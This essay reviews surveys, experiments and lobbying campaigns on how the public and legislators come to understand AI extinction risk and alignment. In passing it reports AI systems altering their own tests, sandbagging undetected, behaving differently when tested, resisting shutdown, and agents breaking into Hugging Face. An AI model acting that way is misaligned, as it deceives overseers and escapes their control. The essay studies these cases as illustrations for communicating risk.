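|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

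Nine of the 15 relative newcomers changed their answers, all upwards. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all nine going up would have been (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the same calculation gives (1/2)², or 1 in 4. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but they call the result tentative, and two people are too few to need an explanation.

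Before the talk, estimates did not differ significantly between people who knew more about the subject and those who knew less. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. This fits poorly with the deficit model, because if learning the arguments made people more pessimistic, those who already knew them should have arrived more worried than newcomers. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because newcomers who attend a talk with this title are probably more worried than most newcomers.

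### How much the talk explains

The audience was unusual in other ways. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40 per cent of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. We therefore can't infer from the study how a typical voter would react. The study also leaves out half the people in the room, and some of the 40 who took only the first survey may have left early because the case did not convince them.

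Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from other effects of the evening. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they felt they were expected to. Anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it, as the paper acknowledges. A talk by a persuasive sceptic might have moved the same audience as far in the other direction.

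Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book whose case the study tested, and co-wrote the study itself. He therefore had an interest in the result, although this does not make the numbers wrong, and the paper plainly lists most of these limitations. A replication by researchers with no connection to the book would be more valuable than another study of his own talks with a larger audience.

People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as the "sense of greater clarity" that comes with updating beliefs, but it could equally come from listening to a fluent, confident speaker. The newcomers had also moved further from the typical AI researcher, who put the risk at 5 per cent in 2023. The rise in confidence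 does not show whether the audience or the researchers are closer to the truth.

### What a test of understanding would have asked

Listeners at Harvard did not have to explain why alignment is hard. If a listener raised their estimate from 50 to 70 per cent, the survey would have recorded the same change whether they had understood the sugar example or had concluded that a man who runs an AI institute must know what he is talking about.

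A better test would use a case that Soares had not mentioned, so that nobody could pass by repeating his images. Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to manage its waiting list and rewards it when the list gets shorter. The survey could ask:

| Question | An answer that shows understanding | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong even if nobody misuses the system? | It could remove patients who still need treatment, because the reward depends only on the length of the list | It could come to hate the patients |
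| It has started removing patients. Why can't the developers just delete the instruction responsible? | The behaviour came from training, so there may be no such instruction | The programmers who wrote the instruction have left |
| It behaved well in 1,000 tests. What does that tell the hospital? | It behaves well in conditions like the tests, but may not elsewhere | It is safe, or it must have been pretending |
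| Why do some researchers expect to solve such problems? | They can study weaker systems, and the remedies may carry over to stronger ones | They haven't heard the arguments |

The third question would identify people who had become too suspicious as well as those who were too trusting, and the fourth would require respondents to state a view that Soares rejects. Someone could answer all four well and still put the risk at 2 per cent. Graders should not see that estimate or know whether an answer was given before or after the talk.

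The organisers could also have created a comparison group without holding a second event. If they had randomly assigned half the audience to answer these questions on arrival and the other half on leaving, the difference between the halves would have measured what people learned, and nobody would have seen the questions twice. They could have emailed the audience a month later to check whether people remembered it. Social pressure would matter less in such a test, because people can raise their estimate of the risk to fit in but can't give an explanation they don't know.

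## Experiments on how messages about AI risk are received

Most people will see headlines, short videos and campaign messages about AI, but will never read a book or attend a talk about alignment. Researchers have tested dozens of such messages on more than 20,000 people. Many of the tests compare framings, which put different aspects of an issue first. Nearly all the tests measure whether people became more worried or more willing to support regulation.

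### News items tested before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory ran what appear to be the first experiments on how people respond to messages about AI risk. *Paper Summary* describes the first round, in which 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 per cent beforehand to 20.3 per cent afterwards.

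In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more news items on 350 Americans, 50 per item. Before and after seeing their item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction, estimated the probability that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as having increased if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

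An item from The Economist raised awareness in 52 per cent of its audience, and two items from Fox News did so in about 30 per cent. Yudkowsky's article in Time, which argued for shutting down AI development, raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News. But the outlets ran different stories, and one of the Fox items showed the White House responding to concerns about AI. Researchers would have to show the same article under different logos to isolate the effect of trust. The 22-point gap between The Economist and Fox also has a margin of error of about 19 points, with only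 50 people per item. Comparing the best of seven items with the worst exaggerates the difference.

Participants who read that AI might wipe out humanity, and are then asked the same question about extinction again, can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Even so, many did not name AI. Only about 12 per cent had named it at the start, so probably more than a third of those shown The Economist's item still left it off the list afterwards.

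Like the survey at the Harvard book talk, these tests had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of an article from the effect of answering the same questions twice. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who gets a message, so the groups with and without it are alike on average.

### Experiments with a control group

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read nothing, and the others read a frightening article, a hopeful one or a mixture of the two. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The hopeful one also described efforts to reduce the risk.

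The frightening article had the largest effect on how people rated the risk. Of those who read it, 9 per cent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article raised it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance, and its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work.

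This is fairly good evidence that a message can mention misalignment and catastrophe openly and still win support for regulation. It doesn't show that misalignment was the persuasive part, because every article also covered misuse. A commenter pointed out that there was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna urges caution, calling the work "highly imperfect" and acknowledging that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

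Some critics would prefer campaigners not to talk about catastrophe at all, because they think it distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, quotes an editorial in which Nature asked people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

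Participants read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, these were about existential threats, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. A control group read no headlines.

The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results for present harms were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. In the third, which had 4,800 participants, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher than the control group did, a difference that could easily be due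 to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any true reduction was probably small.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if all 69 were false, about 3.5 of them (69 × 0.05) would pass the usual significance test by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, the drop in the second experiment narrowly missed significance. A better reason to doubt the drop is that it did not reappear in a larger experiment.

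*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to support the broader claim that people who worry about one danger of AI tend to worry about others too. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". However, the experiments measured only what individuals thought just after reading. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments limited time, so debate about extinction could still displace debate about bias even if no reader became less concerned about bias.

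Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, whose members tend to be liberal and educated. They balanced their samples for ideology and gender, which partly corrects for this skew.

### Which messages people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

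Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message three or four times on average. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

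Choosing between messages is easier than rating each one separately, and it prevents respondents from calling everything important. But the scores are only relative. Someone could rank jobs first and existential risk last whether all 18 messages would persuade them to sign a petition or none would. The ranking is therefore compatible with the Oxford experiment, in which articles about catastrophe raised support for regulation compared with reading nothing.

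Focus groups also gave Trippenbach and colleagues a reason to doubt that jobs, the winning theme, would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children may be more useful to a campaign, because they all did well and the subject appeals to both parties.

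Trippenbach and colleagues say messages about existential risk performed poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. The test also covered only three messages about existential risk, and others might do better.

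In the same month, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, on a scale from 0 to 4. Travis M.'s *Study Report* lists misinformation, scams and authoritarian control as the top three. Jobs came fourth, the gradual handover of control to AI systems seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Neighbouring items in the ranking were often too close to separate, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12.

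Messages about jobs may therefore have done best partly because no message about misinformation or scams was tested. Relationships with AI ranked fifteenth in the Clearer Thinking study, ahead only of the suffering of AI systems, so the messages about children probably succeeded because they were about children, not because the public worries about AI companions in general. This is a guess, since the two studies used different questions and the Clearer Thinking list had no item about children's safety.

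The Clearer Thinking study also included a randomised experiment. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest read the definition and a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail about the dangers of AI does not meaningfully increase their concern. But every participant read at least a definition of every problem, so the experiment can't show how a first mention affects concern. An average over 16 problems could also hide a larger effect on one of them.

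The longer description of superintelligence came closer to explaining alignment than most of the messages in these studies. In its example, an inventor tells a superintelligent system to make as much money as possible. The system would try to take over the world's resources and prevent anyone from stopping it, because both would help it make money. Readers could learn why a system might resist being switched off. But they could also conclude that the inventor should have chosen a better goal, because the description assumes that an inventor can put a chosen goal into the system, which developers can't yet do reliably.

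Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows how they react to each part of a message. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation.

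In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future risks seem plausible.

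The finding makes sense, because listeners who distrust chief executives can still be impressed by an event. But the focus groups had no control group, and the summary gives neither scores nor the number of participants. Engagious had also revised the script to say that AI is dehumanising, instead of that it is making people dumber, and to admit that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have contributed to the better reception.

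The second script prompted participants to mention films such as *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These gave them a familiar but not necessarily accurate way to picture the danger.

### Whether anyone tested understanding

None of these studies tested whether people understood why alignment is hard. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, came closest. It includes three randomised survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, which the institute dates to between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read one of 32 short messages, mostly about bias in AI, and a control group read nothing.

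The questions that followed covered support for various policies and what the institute called misconceptions about AI. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI does not need human input". Two messages explained that people choose the data, design the system, monitor its results and put them to use. People who read one of these were about 4 to 6 per cent less inclined than the control group to believe that AI doesn't need humans to function, although only one of the two reductions was clearly statistically significant.

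This shows that a paragraph can change what people believe about AI as well as how they feel about it. But the same paragraph might make alignment harder to understand. According to it, people monitor an AI system's results and make sure "it is working as designed". A reader who accepts this will probably find it harder to believe that a coding agent could learn to alter its tests without anyone intending it to. The statement about human input is also out of date, now that agents can work for hours without any.

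In a smaller pilot study, FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people to define AI in their own words, then showed each of them one of five definitions. Afterwards, 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. Participants also scored better on nine statements about AI that they had rated before reading. The institute concluded that seeing a definition improves understanding, but every participant saw one, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions twice. Asking for a definition was the more promising part of the study, because people had to explain AI rather than agree or disagree with statements about it.

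| Study | Participants | Comparison | Did it test understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 | Before and after, no control group | No |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Randomised, with a control group | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Randomised, with a control group | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Messages ranked against each other, no control group | No |
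| Travis M. | 403 | Short or long text at random, no group without text | No |
| Engagious | Not stated | Two rounds of focus groups, no control group | No |
| FrameWorks Institute, main surveys | 7,867 | Randomised, with a control group | Beliefs about what AI is, but not about alignment |

### Familiar harms or the alignment problem

A campaign for laws to prevent loss of control of AI may win support from people who learn nothing about alignment if it talks about jobs. But if it explains alignment instead, people may stop paying attention before they learn anything.

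Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with familiar harms. Politicians respond to issues that voters consider important, and voters rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. While that remains true, lobbyists and officials will largely decide AI policy among themselves. Messages about jobs and children could make AI a higher priority, and some of the laws that follow would also help with catastrophic risks. For example, public anger about a chatbot's role in a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental policy agenda.

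The rankings from the message test and from Clearer Thinking both support this approach, as does Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely than existential ones. Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies in its script whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for a crisis. If people already support these measures, campaigners who only want to get them passed have little reason to explain alignment first.

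But people who support a law for one reason may be satisfied with a version that does nothing about other concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about familiar harms could achieve only age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. Campaigning about jobs is an even less reliable way to get laws that address misalignment. It could, for example, lead to a law that makes companies give six months' notice before they replace workers with AI. That might help the workers, but a company could obey the law while deploying an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test.

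Understanding also matters for the details of laws that do address the danger. A voter who wants compulsory testing because of harm to children may be content once every model has passed, while someone who knows that models can recognise tests would ask how realistic the tests were. Similarly, a kill switch is only useful if somebody notices the problem in time and the system has not found a way around the switch. This is the main reason to state the alignment problem directly, and it holds whichever message is most popular.

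The Oxford experiment offers some evidence for a direct approach, because articles that mentioned misalignment increased support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, which removes one objection to this approach. In a pilot study by Wilson, participants spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

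Wilson based the explanation on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In her version, a child who has inherited a company must hire an adult to run it, and has to judge the candidates by their behavior in tests and interviews. Some candidates want to help, and others want to please the child or take the company's money, but all of them can give good answers. The analogy explains without technical language why doing well in tests doesn't prove good aims. Wilson's percentages show that readers became more concerned, but not whether they could apply the point to an AI system.

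In the Clearer Thinking experiment, longer descriptions did not clearly raise readers' concern. This is the main evidence against explaining more, but it is evidence of failure only if the descriptions were meant to worry people. Readers may have understood superintelligence better without becoming more concerned.

The choice may also be less stark than the campaigns assume, because some familiar harms are alignment failures. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give answers that users rate highly. The chatbot may learn to agree with whatever a user says, including a lonely teenager who says that life is hopeless. Nobody at the company wanted or programmed this. A parent who understands how it happened has learned that a score can reward the wrong behavior, which is also why a coding agent might alter the tests it is supposed to pass. Job losses don't illustrate the problem in the same way,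 because an AI system that replaces a worker may be doing exactly what its developers intended.

Nobody seems to have tested a message that explains how AI is trained. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a message about AI and jobs, one about AI and children, the message about children with an explanation of the training added, or no message. They could then measure support for regulation and ask everyone what might go wrong with an unfamiliar system, such as one rewarded for shortening a hospital's waiting list.

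The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose 30 per cent of people who read the plain message about children can answer the question, and the explanation raises this to 40 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.1² ≈ 350 people in each group. Four groups would require about 1,400 people, less than half the number in the smallest of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments.

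## ControlAI's briefings of legislators in Britain and the United States

Since late 2024, the campaign group ControlAI has offered legislators 45-minute meetings, which leave far more room for explanation than a headline or a campaign message. It began in Britain and later expanded to the United States, Canada and Germany. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, but it does not oppose AI in general. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, calls other AI "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness". He also rejects the "pacing" that the heads of AI companies proposed in September 2026, because he thinks developing superintelligence more slowly would lead to the same outcome. For a similar reason, ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres.

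The fullest account of the meetings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI. She briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

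By her estimate, 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few followed the debate about AI's risks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom handle constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so hardly any office had someone who could study the subject. Many legislators welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

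One in three of the legislators who met with ControlAI went on to back its campaign publicly. People had told the group at the outset that no legislator would sign anything so strongly worded.

### From the signatories to the request

García Martínez starts by handing legislators the list of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some legislators remark that even Bill Gates is on the list. She starts with the signatories because if she simply said that AI might wipe out humanity, the legislator would ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser lacks the authority to answer convincingly that early in the conversation. She then asks why the signatories are concerned, which leads to a discussion of how developers make AI.

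Some legislators suspect that the chief executives of AI companies are hyping their products to attract investment. ControlAI's briefer replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some AI company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

She explains the technology mainly through the phrase "AI is grown, not built", which corrects the common belief that programmers write an AI system's rules. She cites a podcast in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that people understand about 3 per cent of how such systems work. She adds that, besides tools, companies are now developing agents, which act with little human instruction.

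She waits until then to give examples of AI behaving badly, because talk of scheming systems confuses people who don't yet know how AI works. Her main example is a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. She also brings newspaper articles, which legislators often ask to keep.

To make the case for regulation, she compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. She can also point to a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, in which 87 per cent of the British public supported requiring AI developers to do the same. She asks the legislator to support the campaign in public.

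The comparison with bridges is a good argument for regulation, but it may hide part of what makes alignment hard. Engineers can learn from loading a bridge with several times the expected traffic because steel bends the same way in a test as in normal use. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A legislator could therefore leave the meeting thinking that suitable tests exist and companies just need to be made to run them.

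"Grown, not built" explains why nobody can find and delete the line of code that made the shopping-site agent alter its tests, but not why the agent learned to alter them. To understand that, a legislator would also have to know that training rewards whatever scores well. García Martínez keeps the explanation short because parliamentarians must be able to defend their support in their own words, and a dense argument may persuade them in the room but be forgotten by the next day.

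### What legislators assumed

One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would stop it from developing a system with unacceptable risks, adding, "That is what boards are for!" This is Wei Dai's halt assumption, held more confidently than Dai's argument requires. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and finds that most people quickly admit they don't.

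Her question raises a reasonable doubt about boards, which a legislator could answer by proposing better ones. But even an excellent board can only stop a danger it knows about, and OpenAI's own leaders did not foresee the Hugging Face break-in.

Other legislators assumed that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. García Martínez explains that it need only work out that doing what its developers want is not the best way to achieve its own long-term goals. Her reading list may sometimes reinforce the legislators' assumption. It includes a Times article headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down", which someone who remembered only the headline could easily take to be about a machine that was afraid to die.

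She also met people who doubted that AI could do much. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Others were defeatist and asked how governments that could not even get videos of suicides removed from the internet would manage something as powerful as superintelligence. She replied that this failure was a reason to act before companies release superintelligence.

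### What a signature shows

Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez looks for actions, such as introducing her to a colleague or signing a public statement. A signature is better evidence than warm thanks that a legislator was persuaded, but the wording of the statement shows that it is poor evidence of what the legislator understood.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, reproduces the full statement that ControlAI asks legislators to sign. According to the statement, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It adds that specialised AI brings benefits, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and concludes that Britain should keep its promise of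 binding regulation on the most powerful systems. It does not explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, so a legislator who expects a hostile state to use it as a weapon could sign without hesitation.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. According to lgonza, about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If that rate applies to 160 people, about 78 signed after a briefing (0.485 × 160), and the other 47 or so signed without one. The true split may differ because the number of meetings is approximate and some were with politicians who had already signed. Still, a good number of the signatories seem to have signed without hearing the explanation first.

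The assessment concludes that the campaign is among the fastest of its kind in recent British politics. The closest comparison is Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI recruited 94 a year. The writers are not independent, as they disclose at the start. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The speed of recruitment indicates how persuasive a campaign is, or how easy its request is to grant, but it is weak evidence of how much legislators learned.

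The estimate that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI has other weaknesses. García Martínez based it on conversations, without a questionnaire, and only with legislators who agreed to meet her. Those who already knew a lot about AI had less reason to accept an introductory briefing, which would make legislators look less informed than they are. But she began by approaching people with a known interest in AI, which would have the opposite effect. ControlAI also has an interest in finding that legislators need briefings. Miotti said in December 2025 that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

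ControlAI could measure what legislators learn at little cost by testing a random half of them before the briefing and the rest afterwards, using the kind of test that would have suited the Harvard audience. With 150 legislators, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 52 per cent in the share who could answer correctly. It would miss smaller gains, but a 45-minute private briefing should produce a large one.

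### Evidence from outside the campaign

Nobody seems to have given legislators such a test. Their speeches and articles are a partial substitute, because legislators must give reasons in them, as García Martínez said they would have to.

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate, on 8 January, by asking whether advanced AI would remain controllable (Hansard, 2026). He quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

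The following month, Lord Hunt set out his reasons at greater length in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites warnings of grave danger or loss of control from Amodei, MI5, Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. He also argues that companies feel compelled to race because their competitors are racing. These are sensible reasons for a politician to take a danger seriously, but they resemble the list of eminent names that opens a ControlAI briefing much more than the part about how AI is grown. He may understand that part well and have decided that names would persuade more readers.

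According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Baroness Berger is leading the push in London through ControlAI. On 3 February, the minister, Lord Leong, told the Lords that "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was expected within "the next couple of years". Westminster Brief's *AI superintelligence* reproduces both remarks. She had shortened the timeline from about four years to two and presented a belief held by some experts as a general expectation. She may have been pressing the minister rather than misunderstanding him, but other members who relied on her version would have been misled about what experts think.

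Legislators also have access to less partisan explanations. The House of Lords Library, which prepares neutral briefings for members, describes "theoretical pathways" by which people could lose control of AI, and adds that it is uncertain how likely or serious this is. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, alongside Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI at work. A hearing lets legislators press witnesses for their reasons and compare the answers, which is hard to do with a list of signatures.

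The best sign that some legislators have learned the details is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims and weak controls on how companies train and use models internally. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a regulator that could pause risky training and testing as well as block a release. That proposal assumes that a model can be dangerous before customers have access to it. But committee staff help write reports, so the 11 MPs who made these recommendations may not all be able to explain them.

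### The briefings in Congress

ControlAI began work in Washington in mid-2025 and reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff. Most were probably staff. According to lgonza's assessment, ControlAI met 18 members, about 3 per cent of Congress, and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees.

Meetings with staff may still be worthwhile. García Martínez found that British staffers asked more questions than the politicians they worked for and were franker about what they did not understand. Staffers also decide what the politician sees. But a politician who hears about alignment through staff gets a summary of a summary, and the reasoning is probably the first thing cut.

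ControlAI also asks more of American legislators than it first asked of British ones. It argues for a worldwide prohibition, and Miotti says the group has shown a draft bill to offices of both parties.

A roundtable on 16 April 2026 gives some idea of what members of Congress ask about AI when nobody prompts them to discuss superintelligence. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a discussion of "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, one member worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and another asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to make pornographic images of real people. A third raised AI's use in the war with Iran and its energy consumption.

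Two members came closer to alignment. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He was asking how bad things could get, and Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered in the same terms, saying he didn't think AI was going to kill us. But he also wanted the government to fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work", which is the point of "grown, not built".

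Representative John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own "moral" conclusion. Whether this would be misalignment depends on why the system refused. A model that its developers had trained to refuse would be doing what they intended, and the army's disagreement would be with the company. But if the refusal had emerged from training without anyone intending it, the army would have the same problem as the owners of the shopping site. The report of the meeting doesn't mention anyone drawing this distinction, which would matter to anyone writing a law about military AI.

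The report selects the most striking remarks, so it can't show how many members understood the difficulty. Their concerns resemble those of the public in the surveys. Both groups mention several familiar harms and a fear of destruction, but nobody connects that fear to how AI systems learn.

### What AI companies tell the same people

British MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. At the American roundtable, one panellist described using AI to speed up manufacturing. Representative Eric Burlison called it the closest thing to Star Trek he had ever seen, and later asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

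British ministers hear from the AI industry far more often than from its critics. lgonza used public records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 to count ministers' AI-related meetings, and found at least 530 with the industry or its supporters and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. lgonza warns that the comparison with ControlAI is not like-for-like, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers, and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The records also don't show what anyone said.

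There is better evidence of what companies told the Commons business committee. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe and judge their own models against them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

Developers can keep their promise in good faith and still release a model whose faults they have not found. The belief that a board would step in has the same weakness. The promise also does not cover accidents before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

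AI companies also warn about the technology. ControlAI's briefing works partly because the heads of those companies signed a warning about extinction. A legislator may therefore hear from the same firm that AI could end humanity and that the firm can be trusted to decide when its models are safe. The second claim is hard to judge without some understanding of why tests can mislead the people who run them.

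### What followed in Britain

About half of the 93 signatories at Westminster in May 2026 were MPs, roughly 7 per cent of the House of Commons. In March, a cross-party group led by the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected this "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

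On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Because the definition depends on a system's abilities and not its aims, officials would not have to judge whether a powerful system was aligned, which nobody can yet do reliably. They would still have to measure its capabilities, and OpenAI's Astra has shown that a model told to underperform can do so undetected. The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting the "precursors" of superintelligence, which would give officials a chance to act earlier.

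More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). But it was "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security (Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without government support, though they can put pressure on ministers.

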